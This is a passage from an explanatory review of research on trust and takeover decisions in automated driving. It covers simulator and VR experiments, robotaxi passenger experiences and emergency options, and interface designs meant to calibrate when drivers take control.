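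chance of this sign if the automation will fail / chance of this sign if it will cope > ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a needless takeover / cost of a missed one)

where q is the failure rate. An alarm that is moderate but not strong occurs in 30% of failures and 9% of other situations, a ratio of 3.3. In the first row of the table the right-hand side is 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, so the driver should take over. In the second it is 9.99, so the driver should wait.

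When the automation's failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a driver with well-calibrated trust will miss a larger share of the failures. The best policy changes from missing 10% of them to missing 40%, though missed takeovers still fall from 10 to 4 per 10,000 cases.

That does not excuse the delay in the Swedish experiment. The relevant failure rate is the one for the situation the driver faces, and a car that is nearly perfect on an empty road can still be almost certain to hit a stationary object. The researchers had also told drivers that objects in the lane might require them to act.

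The example also assumes that every takeover prompted by a real failure succeeds. On public roads, the safety margin usually kept shrinking for a moment after drivers took over, which is a reason to take over earlier than the table suggests.

The alarm that Wang and Zhou tested for predicting takeovers involves a similar trade-off. Allowing the false alarm rate to rise from 2.3% to 10% of the episodes where the automation stayed on increased the share of disengagements it detected from 33% to 57%.

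### Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain

A driver can take over needlessly and still have decided well given what they knew, or decide badly and avoid a crash by luck. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, proposed two measures for judging the decision rather than its result. The measures apply when the automation suggests an action and the driver chooses whether to follow it.

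The researchers first asked 315 people in China to rate combinations of suggestion and decision from −10 to 10, assuming that the suggestion was correct. The ends of the scale stood for extreme outcomes, such as causing or saving a life. For possible cross traffic at a junction, the average ratings were:

| | Driver avoids | Driver does not avoid |
|---|---|---|
| System correctly suggests avoiding | 5.57 | −3.96 |
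| System correctly suggests not avoiding | 0.25 | 2.77 |

Real suggestions are sometimes wrong, so the value of a decision depends on the system's accuracy, p:

expected gain = p × rating if the suggestion is correct + (1 − p) × rating if the opposite suggestion is correct

Actual Achieved Gain is the sum of these values for the decisions a driver made. Optimal Perceived Gain is the highest sum the driver could have achieved. The gap between them shows how far the driver fell short of the best choices.

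Suppose the system is 90% accurate and suggests not avoiding. Following the suggestion is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, while avoiding anyway is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78. Following is therefore the better choice, even though it will sometimes turn out badly. At 60% accuracy, following is worth only 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38. Following is the better choice only when accuracy is above about 79%.

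In these ratings, failing to avoid a real danger lowers the score by 5.57 + 3.96 = 9.53 points, and avoiding needlessly lowers it by 2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52. A possible collision counts as less than four times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That ratio is hard to accept as a measure of actual harm, and probably reflects how people use a scale with fixed ends. If collisions counted for more, the "optimal" driver would take avoiding action much more often.

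Zhang and colleagues then had 54 people make decisions in a simulator by pressing keys. With no time limit, they gained on average 15% less than the optimum. Another 54 people had to decide quickly, with suggestions from a system described as 90% accurate. The gap was 24% with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. Under time pressure, people followed the system's suggestions more often when a collision was possible, and more often chose the cautious option when overtaking or selecting a route.

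In a further test with eight people, the system beeped only in situations where earlier participants had tended to decide badly. Participants achieved 79% of the optimal gain with these selective beeps, 41% when the system always beeped and 29% when it never did. The difference is large, but each person made only 12 decisions per condition, and the tasks and time limits varied at random. The beeps also depended on the type of situation, not on how the individual driver was deciding.

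These measures could help researchers distinguish a poor decision from an unlucky one, but they need a known accuracy and a clear suggestion from the system. The Swedish drivers had neither, and had about three seconds to judge for themselves whether the car would brake.

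## A shared virtual-reality ride: passengers who cannot take the wheel

Unlike the Swedish drivers, who could have braked at any moment, a passenger in a robotaxi (a Level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel) cannot take over. Researchers therefore need another way to tell when passengers become uneasy. In *When three share the ride*, Morkute, Bazilinskyy and colleagues gave people a button to hold down whenever they lost trust in the vehicle.

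### Three people and a button

Thirty-six people rode through a virtual-reality town in 12 groups of three, with one person in the driver's seat, one beside them and one behind. The automation drove on some trips, and the person in the driver's seat drove on others. Both kinds of trip had a routine version and an urgent one. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the rides and after each trip, and the researchers analysed what group members said to each other.

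Passengers held the button for only 2.51% of the urgent automated trip, compared with 5.57% of the routine one, although one might expect urgency to make people trust an automated car less. Over ten minutes, that would be about 15 seconds compared with 33.

The questionnaire results were similar. Trust was lowest after the routine automated trip and highest after the urgent trip with a human driver, when it was above the level participants had reported beforehand. After the urgent automated trip, trust did not differ significantly from that starting level.

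A few participants may have raised the button averages considerably. Button use varied most on the routine automated trip, where some participants reacted strongly and others never pressed the button. If three of the 36 had each held it for 40% of that trip, they alone would account for 3.3 of the average's 5.57 percentage points.

### How well the button tracks trust

Morkute and colleagues report that people who held the button longer on automated trips gave lower trust ratings afterwards, with a correlation of r(118) = −0.41. The number in brackets is normally two less than the number of data points, which implies 120 points, but 36 people making two automated trips each produce only 72.

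The extra 48 may be the passengers on the human-driven trips, since the person driving could not use the button and the other two people in each of 12 groups made two such trips as passengers. If so, the correlation mixes both kinds of trip. People trusted a human driver more and pressed less when one was driving, which could produce some of the correlation even if button presses were only weakly related to trust within automated trips.

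A correlation of −0.41 would be statistically significant with either 72 or 120 independent points, but these points are not independent because each person contributed several and the groups sometimes discussed whether to press the button. In the extreme case, where each group counts as one observation, there are only 12 points and the same correlation would not be significant (p is about 0.19). Pressing the button is probably related to trust, but −0.41 is an uncertain estimate of how strongly.

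Not pressing is also hard to interpret. Some participants sounded resigned or had lost interest, so a passenger who has given up on the car may look the same in the data as one who is content.

### Why the routine trip did worse

The conversations suggest several reasons for distrust. Morkute and colleagues sorted them into six themes:

| Theme | Groups (of 12) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The car's driving | 11 | It stopped in a poor place |
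| Unclear navigation | 8 | It seemed to be going in circles |
| Missing feedback | 8 | It turned without signalling |
| Human and automated driving compared | 7 | The automation was smoother than the participant |
| The surroundings | 6 | There were no other cars |
| Real life | 6 | Videos of driverless taxis |

Missing feedback gives passengers good reason to doubt the automation. The car did not use its indicators, which one passenger called "a major oversight", and it sometimes stopped without explanation. A human driver can explain a stop when a passenger asks.

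Unclear navigation explains less, because human drivers also got lost. When one asked whether to turn left or right, passengers could tell the driver was unsure, but they had to guess whether the automated car was circling on purpose.

Neither problem explains why the routine automated trip did worse than the urgent one unless it was more common or more noticeable on the routine trip. Morkute and colleagues think the problems were probably more noticeable, because people had more attention to spare for the car's behaviour when little was happening, and a pause or a cautious manoeuvre looked pointless on an empty road. People on the urgent trip may also have been too busy to press the button, but that would not explain the questionnaire results, since they answered the questionnaire after the trip.

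The study cannot settle this because the researchers did not log the car's position. They say button use peaked around critical moments, but acknowledge that they could not match presses precisely to events such as a lane change or an unexpected stop.

The human driver's advantage may also be partly social. Morkute and colleagues think passengers found it reassuring that a person was in charge, even though they had no control themselves. But the driver was another participant sitting within earshot, so passengers may have held down the distrust button less and given higher ratings out of politeness.

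Perceived danger seems to have played a small part in the virtual-reality passengers' loss of trust. The streets were empty, and one passenger said that without other cars they were not really afraid. Unlike the Delft participants, whose trust fell after dangerous merges, these passengers lost trust when the car's behaviour made no sense to them.

### When the vehicle hesitates

Unexplained pauses are one form of vehicle hesitation, a visible delay or wavering in a manoeuvre. Vehicle hesitation is different from the driver hesitation in the drift-diffusion experiments. The car may creep forward at a junction and stop again, or brake long before it needs to. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tells passengers that sometimes "the car just needs a moment to decide how to proceed".

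Aggressive driving lowers trust because the car seems dangerous, but hesitant driving might lower it because the car seems incompetent, even when no one is at risk. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, tested this idea with 13 people in a driving simulator. Everyone first experienced a smooth automated drive, then an aggressive and a hesitant one on the same route, in random order. The aggressive car hit the kerb, ran wide in corners and accelerated too hard. The hesitant car stopped for too long, crept forward and braked early.

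Aggressive driving significantly reduced trust compared with the smooth drive, but hesitant driving did not (p = 0.77). The ratings of competence and discomfort changed as follows:

| Change from the smooth drive | Aggressive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Rated competence | −1.42 | −0.50 |
| Discomfort | +1.85 | +0.27 |

The discomfort ratings fit the idea that aggression feels more threatening, but the competence ratings don't fit the idea that hesitation looks less competent. The aggressive car's competence rating fell almost three times as much as the hesitant one's. This is not surprising, because the aggressive car hit the kerb, which is bad driving as well as dangerous. A fairer test would compare hesitation with fast, assertive driving without mistakes.

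With 13 people, the experiment could also have missed a real effect of hesitation. The p-value implies a small average change in trust, but the results are still compatible with a fall of up to about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual changes. Participants also had a distrust button, but the article does not report how often they pressed it.

Li and colleagues suggest that eye movements reveal a loss of trust that the questionnaire did not detect. The number of long fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot for more than 0.4 seconds, rose from about 115 in the smooth drive to 201 in the hesitant one. But a car that creeps and makes long stops presumably takes longer to cover the same route, which leaves time for more fixations. The average long fixation lasted between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds in both drives. Brain activity over the front of the head also changed, but in both the aggressive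 and the hesitant drives.

Passengers in real robotaxis disagree about hesitation. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. One passenger found slow, cautious driving reassuring after riding with human drivers who sped through yellow lights. Others complained that the cars let everyone go first. One described meeting another robotaxi at a turn, where both cars stood still for ten or twenty minutes while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead.

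A hesitant car can also frighten passengers. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car drove so abnormally slowly that the researcher panicked and wanted to get out. A measure of perceived risk based on closing speed or distance would not detect this fear.

### What a frightened robotaxi passenger can do

The researcher looked for an emergency button but could not see one. Eventually they noticed a telephone icon on the screen and called customer service. A remote safety driver took over and stopped the car, but nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

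Deng and He then looked for safety equipment and found that it was often hard to notice or understand. Cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but nothing in the car explained what it did. In one case, a safety video told passengers to press a door-release button in an emergency, but the sign on the door said to pull the handle twice, and a frightened passenger would find it hard to work out which was right.

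Waymo's passengers can end a ride more directly. According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, they can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car will look for a safe place to stop. Support staff may then call to check on them. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes a Waymo statement listing other options, including calling emergency services through the app.

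| What the passenger does | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Taps "Pull over" | The car chooses where and when to stop |
| Calls support | A person answers and can arrange help |
| Changes the destination or adds a stop | The car changes its route |
| Calls the emergency services | Help has to reach the car |

None of these options can replace the brake. In the merge with a time to collision of 4 seconds, the danger would have passed, or the crash would have happened, before the car found somewhere to pull over. The options are more useful against sustained unease, such as during a whole ride in a car that keeps wavering. But if people outside are threatening the passenger, as in the incidents Jalopnik describes, the passenger may not want the car to stop at all.

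California requires robotaxi operators to let passengers contact them during the ride and to give a timely and complete response. The California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated safety plan for Waymo on 14 August in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan includes a prompt on the car's screen for passengers who need support urgently, and lets support staff arrange another car when a trip is interrupted.

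Contacting the operator is least reliable when many cars fail at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the SOS button nor the phone on the rear screen brought effective help, and traffic police rescued the passenger.

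Another passenger had an easier time. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the passenger recalls waiting ten minutes for staff, though the screen had shown a five-minute wait, and then pressing the SOS button. Someone answered within seconds and said the passenger could get out. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Doing so on an elevated road would have been much more dangerous.

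凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's remote computers, although FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. If a lost connection was the cause, a help button that uses the same network could fail along with the car. One of the passengers Deng and He interviewed had already asked for a physical emergency button because they feared network problems. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, instead requires the car to handle the situation by itself when communication or remote assistance fails.

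### How often passengers ask to stop

No public figures appear to exist on how often passengers end a robotaxi ride because they are frightened. California collects unusually detailed data but does not require operators to report this. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers "stoppage events", in which a car has stopped and cannot continue without outside help, so it excludes a car that pulls over at a passenger's request and could drive on. Operators must report an individual stoppage only if it lasts at least two minutes, so most brief hesitations also go unreported. Waymo maintains that the fleet data in its quarterly reports, including data on reportable stoppages, are confidential.

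Complaints are the closest public measure. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles the California filings, gives 13.0 complaints per 100,000 completed Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo completed 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips passengers requested, so that rate amounts to about 480 complaints in three months.

That number could be much higher or lower than the number of frightened passengers. Some complaints are about other matters, such as blocked lanes or customer service, and a passenger who taps "Pull over" and walks the rest of the way may never complain. Waymo could estimate this better from its own records by counting early stops and noting what passengers tell the support staff who call them.

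There are no good figures for passengers who never ride again, either. Deng and He interviewed only people who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months, which leaves out anyone who had given up earlier. Some of these passengers limited their use. One avoided robotaxis in heavy traffic, for fear of getting stuck, and in places with many pedestrians. Another was less willing to take one the more people were in the car. Passengers can also give up more easily than owners, who have already paid for the automation. After one bad ride, a passenger can order a taxi with a driver next time.

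## Interface and driving-style experiments: how design changes the urge to take over

When drivers can still take control, designers want to prevent needless takeovers without discouraging necessary ones. They can tell the driver what the car is doing, let the driver influence it without switching the automation off, or make the car drive less alarmingly. Most experiments on these ideas measure trust and fewer measure what drivers do, although trust and behavior don't always change together.

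### Announcing the merge

In a second simulator experiment in He's Delft thesis, 22 drivers supervised a Level 2 system at 100 km/h while cars merged 5 or 25 metres ahead. The automation responded by braking gently (2 m/s²), braking hard (8 m/s²) or changing lane. Each driver completed five drives of about ten minutes, one without an interface and four with different interfaces.

All four interfaces showed a bird's-eye view of nearby traffic and a message that the car had detected a merging vehicle. Two added what the car was about to do, such as "we are slowing down". The messages appeared on a screen, and two interfaces also read them aloud. They came four seconds before the merge began, because most people in an online pilot trusted the car more with early messages. A real car would have to predict the merge that far ahead from the other car's indicator or a radio signal.

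Trust was highest with the fullest interface, which gave both kinds of information on the screen and aloud. It was significantly higher than with the two interfaces that left out the car's next manoeuvre, but He lists no significant difference in trust from driving with no interface at all. The effect on perceived risk narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050). Braking hardly changed:

| Interface | Drivers who braked (of 22) |
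|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Merging car, on screen | 11 |
| Merging car and next manoeuvre, on screen | 13 |
| Merging car, on screen and spoken | 13 |
| Merging car and next manoeuvre, on screen and spoken | 10 |

Whether someone braked depended much more on the person than on the interface. Eight drivers braked in all five drives and eight in none, and those who always braked trusted the car less and felt more at risk.

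Participants braked only when a car merged 5 metres ahead and the automation braked hard. A supervising driver has good reason to brake then, so it is probably good that the messages did not prevent it. Nobody braked in the milder events, even without an interface, so the experiment could not show whether messages prevent needless braking in them. A preliminary experiment, in which each person tried only one interface, had found some reduction in braking.

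### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested explanations of varying accuracy in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. Thirty people drove a simulated Level 3 car in which a small humanoid robot asked them to take over for roadworks, fog and similar problems. The robot gave half of them only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the others was wrong.

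In the first drive, the robot explained at once what was happening and why. In the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more. Drivers could ignore its takeover requests, and the car would then avoid the obstacle by itself. The experiment therefore measured compliance with takeover requests and provides little evidence about takeovers that drivers initiate.

Drivers complied about equally often with the accurate and inaccurate robot when they received full explanations, but they complied less with the inaccurate robot when explanations were given on request (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

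That would be a serious problem for any reassuring interface, but the result rests on nine refusals out of 240 requests. The published test statistics fit the following split:

| Drivers who refused a request | Inaccurate robot (of 15) | Accurate robot (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation on request | 4 | 0 |

If this split is right, drivers refused the inaccurate robot almost as often when it explained everything as when it did not. More of the difference came from the accurate robot, whose requests two drivers refused in the first drive and nobody refused in the second. The full explanations always came first, so drivers may simply have got used to the task.

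Accuracy had a clearer effect on how quickly drivers took over. Drivers with the accurate robot took control 1.5 seconds after its request on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the inaccurate one, perhaps because the latter first checked whether the robot was right. A car at 100 km/h travels about 25 metres in that extra time. The type of explanation did not significantly affect takeover time or trust ratings.

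### A message to watch for pedestrians

A display can also tell drivers when to pay attention. In *Enhancing Trust in Automated Driving*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Nair (2020) tested such a display with 34 people in a moving simulator. They could watch documentaries while a Level 3 car drove through a town. Once in each of four drives, a pedestrian stepped out unexpectedly and the driver had to brake.

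In two of the four drives, the message "Monitoring Zone!" appeared beforehand to show that pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, and drivers pressed a button to confirm they had seen it. In two drives, a collision warning came just before the danger, with a short pulse of the brakes, flashing red lights and a beep. One drive had both the message and the warning, and one had neither.

| Average trust (0 to 6) | Neither | Message | Warning | Both |
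|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with Level 2 experience | 3.17 | 3.95 | 4.24 | 4.56 |
| Drivers without it | 3.37 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 3.62 |

The message increased trust only among drivers who had used Level 2 systems before, but it had no significant effect on how many drivers hit the pedestrian (p = 0.5). The collision warning did reduce collisions (p = 0.04). Drivers with Level 2 experience hit fewer pedestrians overall than the others. The thesis treated each person's four drives as if they came from different people, which makes these p-values less reliable.

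An online experiment with 225 people found a similar gap between how informed people felt and how informed they were. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of adding information to a takeover request with a version that had none. Abstract information improved people's subjective ratings but not their measured awareness of the traffic situation.

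### Showing how well the car is coping

Displays that show the automation's limits can lower drivers' trust while improving their responses. *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) describes two simulator studies of such displays. In one, Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how able the car was to keep driving itself in snow. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less and spent less time looking at the road, but took over faster when they had to.

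Kunze and colleagues (2019) gave drivers continuous feedback on the automation's performance. When visibility was poor, these drivers trusted the car less, watched the road more and did less of their other tasks. The two studies had different results on whether such displays make people watch the road. In both, the display lowered trust for a good reason, and a designer who judged these displays by average trust would have rejected them.

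### Steering without switching the automation off

In many cars, turning the steering wheel switches off lane centring. With cooperative steering, lane centring stays on while the driver makes small corrections within the lane. According to *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,260 owners, Ford and Nissan systems had cooperative steering at the time of the study, while Tesla and General Motors systems did not.

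Most drivers believe that their own car lets them make steering corrections without switching off the automation, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Some of them must be wrong, and they could switch it off accidentally. IIHS suggests that this cooperative steering encourages safer habits, but the survey asked owners what they expected and were willing to do, which may differ from what they do on the road.

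*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of steering control in a virtual-reality simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, and in every automated drive it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The 24 drivers could steer but not brake.

With traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight torque (0.2 newton metres) to the wheel. It gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for over a second. With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. Drivers felt the direction the automation was steering as a force in their hands, and they could override it by pushing harder without switching it off.

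With shared control, drivers responded to the failures much sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less peak force on the wheel, and their lowest time to collision was somewhat longer (0.35 standard deviations). Part of the difference in response times may come from measurement, because the researchers defined the start of a response differently for each form of control. The longer time to collision is better evidence that shared control helped, because they measured it the same way for both.

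Drivers also intervened more often with shared control, though again the definitions differed. The extra interventions probably show that intervening had become easy, whereas in a study of takeovers they might suggest distrust. Similarly, on public roads around Delft, drivers frequently overruled a cooperative steering system without losing trust in it.

George and colleagues found that drivers who responded faster felt less in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In their comments, drivers objected to a wheel that resisted them and liked gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go.

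Every automated drive included a failure, and the researchers had told drivers to expect problems. The results therefore apply to necessary interventions and do not show whether shared control leads drivers to steer a car off a good path.

Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues developed a related system that also lets drivers intervene without deactivating the automation (*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, 2023).

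### Letting the driver make the decision

Drivers sometimes object to the automation's decision, such as waiting behind a parked van, but not to its steering or braking. Several researchers have therefore tried letting drivers make only the decision. *Strong Together* describes an interface in which the automation still carries out the manoeuvre and remains the fallback if something goes wrong.

*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) deals with situations in which a slower vehicle blocks the automated car's sensors. The driver checks that the oncoming lane is clear and approves the overtaking manoeuvre on a touchscreen, and the car then carries it out. The car needs this help only until it has moved out far enough for its sensors to detect the road ahead. Both the driver and the car should be able to cancel the manoeuvre if oncoming traffic appears.

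In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues had 32 drivers choose how the car should handle situations it could not resolve alone. The drivers assessed each situation before choosing and handled all of them safely. This is encouraging, but with only 32 drivers, the true share who would make a dangerous choice could still be as high as 9%.

*Should I stay or Should I go?* (2022) describes Sneak Peek, a function for drivers who cannot see enough to decide whether to accept a proposed manoeuvre. It lets them move the automated car sideways to look past an obstacle first.

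These interfaces seem best suited to takeovers prompted by impatience or embarrassment, which owners of Tesla's driver-assistance systems often described. They help less when a driver is suddenly alarmed, because someone facing a merge with 4 seconds to collision has no time to read a question and choose an answer.

### Driving in a less alarming way

A car might also prevent takeovers by avoiding behaviour that prompts them. Walker and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a defensive driving style more than an aggressive one, and a car that kept to the centre of its lane more than one that did not. In their own simulator study, half of the comments about unexpected behaviour were about small steering corrections, although the car never left its lane. These findings are about trust and do not show whether such changes would prevent takeovers.

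The experiment by He provides some evidence about takeovers. When a car merged 5 metres ahead and the automation changed lane, no drivers braked. When the automation stayed behind the merging car and braked hard, 10 to 13 drivers in each condition also braked. The manoeuvre therefore seems to have mattered far more than the messages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing lane also took the car out of danger, but removing the danger is still a good way to prevent a takeover.

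The best driving style may differ between drivers, as it seemed to among the Porsche commuters studied by Schwager and colleagues. Suppose the automation is closing on a slower vehicle at 5 m/s and starts to brake at a time to collision of 5 seconds, when the gap is 25 metres. A driver who normally brakes at 6 seconds has to wait an extra second and may brake first. One who normally brakes at 4 seconds may find the braking too early and press the accelerator.

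If the car starts braking at 6 seconds instead, the first driver has no reason to step in, but the second will be more annoyed. At 6 seconds the gap is 30 metres, and the steady braking needed to avoid a collision falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.42 m/s². Matching the car's braking to each driver's could in principle satisfy both, as long as the car never brakes dangerously late to match a driver who does.

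How steadily an automated car drives may affect perceived risk as much as the distance it keeps from other cars. In an analysis by He of online ratings of motorway videos, perceived risk depended more on the possibility that a neighbouring car would move sideways than on how close it was. If people judge their own car in a similar way, they may tolerate a car that holds a steady path with a narrow gap better than one that leaves a wider gap but wavers.

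### A van blocking half the lane

Suppose a Level 2 car is driving along a two-way street at 50 km/h. A parked van 80 metres ahead blocks half of its lane and hides the oncoming traffic. The car begins to slow because it cannot determine whether it can pass, but the driver cannot tell whether the car has even detected the van.

The car should first show why it is slowing. The screen could display the van, the path the car might take and, in a different colour, the stretch of road hidden from its sensors. A voice could add that the car is slowing because the van blocks its view. This would help the driver tell whether the car is waiting for more information or has failed to detect the van.

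The car also needs a point by which it must have decided. If it brakes at a comfortable rate *b* from speed *v* and wants to stop 5 metres short of the van, that point lies at

decision distance = v² / 2b + 5 metres

With braking of 2 m/s², the decision distance is 53 metres at 50 km/h, and the car reaches that point 1.9 seconds after the van comes into range. If the car first slows to 30 km/h, the decision distance shrinks to 22 metres and the car has 6.0 seconds to decide. Slowing early and smoothly therefore triples the time available to the sensors and the driver.

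At the decision point, the car should pass if it has determined that the road is clear and otherwise stop. It should not creep forward and brake again, because that gives the driver no clue to what it will do next. However, the only experiment on how hesitant driving affects passengers' trust was too small to show how much hesitation matters.

Meanwhile, the driver could press "wait" or "go", or move the car slightly sideways for a better view. "Go" should only give permission, so that the car still cancels the manoeuvre if it detects an oncoming vehicle. If the driver does nothing, the car stops.

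A Level 3 car could not safely keep driving while it waited for someone to answer a takeover request. iMOVE Australia's *CHAD WP1 Factsheet* (2023) cites a 2021 draft Australian rule that such a car must bring itself to a safe state if the driver has not taken over within 10 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in 10 seconds, so here it would have to stop first and then wait for the driver.

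The hardest case is when a driver takes over late, after the car has started moving out around the van. If the driver brakes, the car should brake at once and add force if the driver's braking is too weak. The automation should not resume driving until the driver asks it to. In the Delft merging experiment, it came back on as soon as the driver stopped braking, which would be dangerous with a car in the oncoming lane.

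If the driver turns the wheel, the automation should smoothly reduce its own steering force and let the driver take control. Simulator research suggests that drivers perform worse and feel less comfortable when the automation limits their control during takeovers they started themselves. The wheel could still push back briefly to warn of an oncoming vehicle. *ELI*, a 2026 article on a conversational driving interface, mentions steering wheels that already use force to signal disagreement.

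Experiments support some parts of this design much better than others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Announce the van and the next manoeuvre | Trust rose in merges, but braking did not change |
| Show what the car cannot see | Displays of the car's ability led to faster takeovers in snow |
| Slow early, then pass or stop | Calculation only |
| Let the driver approve or wait | 32 drivers made similar choices safely |
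| Let the driver correct the steering without disengaging | Faster responses to silent failures |
| Add braking after a late takeover | Proposed from road data but not tested there |

None of these experiments combined all the steps, and a driver might well find a voice, a coloured map and two buttons too much to deal with in 6 seconds.

### When reassurance prevents a necessary takeover

Anything that calms drivers may also calm them when they should be alarmed. The high-trust drivers on the Swedish test track already steered later than the rest, so a voice saying that the car had everything under control would probably not have helped them.

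Some researchers have tried to persuade drivers not to take over. *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining* describes a virtual co-driver that does this in safety-critical moments, on the grounds that automation cannot make driving safer if people refuse to use it. Such persuasion is reasonable when the automation is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

The usual response is that displays should show the automation's limits as well as its abilities. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, argue that drivers need to know both to calibrate their trust. The seven-bar display tested in snow supports this, because it made drivers more doubtful of the automation and quicker to take over.

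However, a car can only warn of limits that it detects. If it has not detected a cardboard box, its confidence that the road is clear will be high. A display of what the car has detected may still help, because the driver can see that the box is missing from it, as the Tesla owner at the level crossing could see that the train was missing. But comparing the display with the road takes time and means looking away from the road when the driver most needs to watch it.

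A single message is also unlikely to suit every situation, since the same people can trust a car too little in one place and too much in another. Walker and colleagues showed 62 people nine urban situations in a simulator, pausing each before the car acted, and asked how sure they were that the car would handle it. The researchers then compared these answers with reliability ratings from three engineers developing the vehicle.

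| Situation | Typical trust (1 to 5) | Engineers' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Junction | 4 | 3 |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 |

Reassurance would be useful at the roadblock but harmful at the junction. The engineers' ratings were only informed guesses, because the vehicle was not yet ready for the road. The study also measured only trust, and participants had no reason to take over.

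In the 2020 dissertation *Automated Driving*, Wintersberger reports that interfaces that manage interruptions to the driver's other tasks can help with excessive trust, and that images overlaid on the road can make distrustful drivers more accepting.

A proper test of an interface would include situations that the automation handles and others that it does not, without telling drivers which is which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers took over as follows:

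| | Automation copes | Automation fails | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 40% | 70% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring display | 20% | 45% | 0.7 |
| Informative display | 20% | 85% | 1.9 |

Sensitivity is a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of situation apart. Each percentage is first converted to a position *z* on a normal curve, and then

sensitivity = z(takeovers when the automation fails) − z(takeovers when it copes)

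Both displays halve needless takeovers, but the reassuring one does so by making drivers less willing to act in general, and it doesn't help them recognise a failure. The merging experiment by He never included a failure, and the pedestrian in Nair's experiment always required the driver to brake, so neither experiment could have revealed this difference between the displays.
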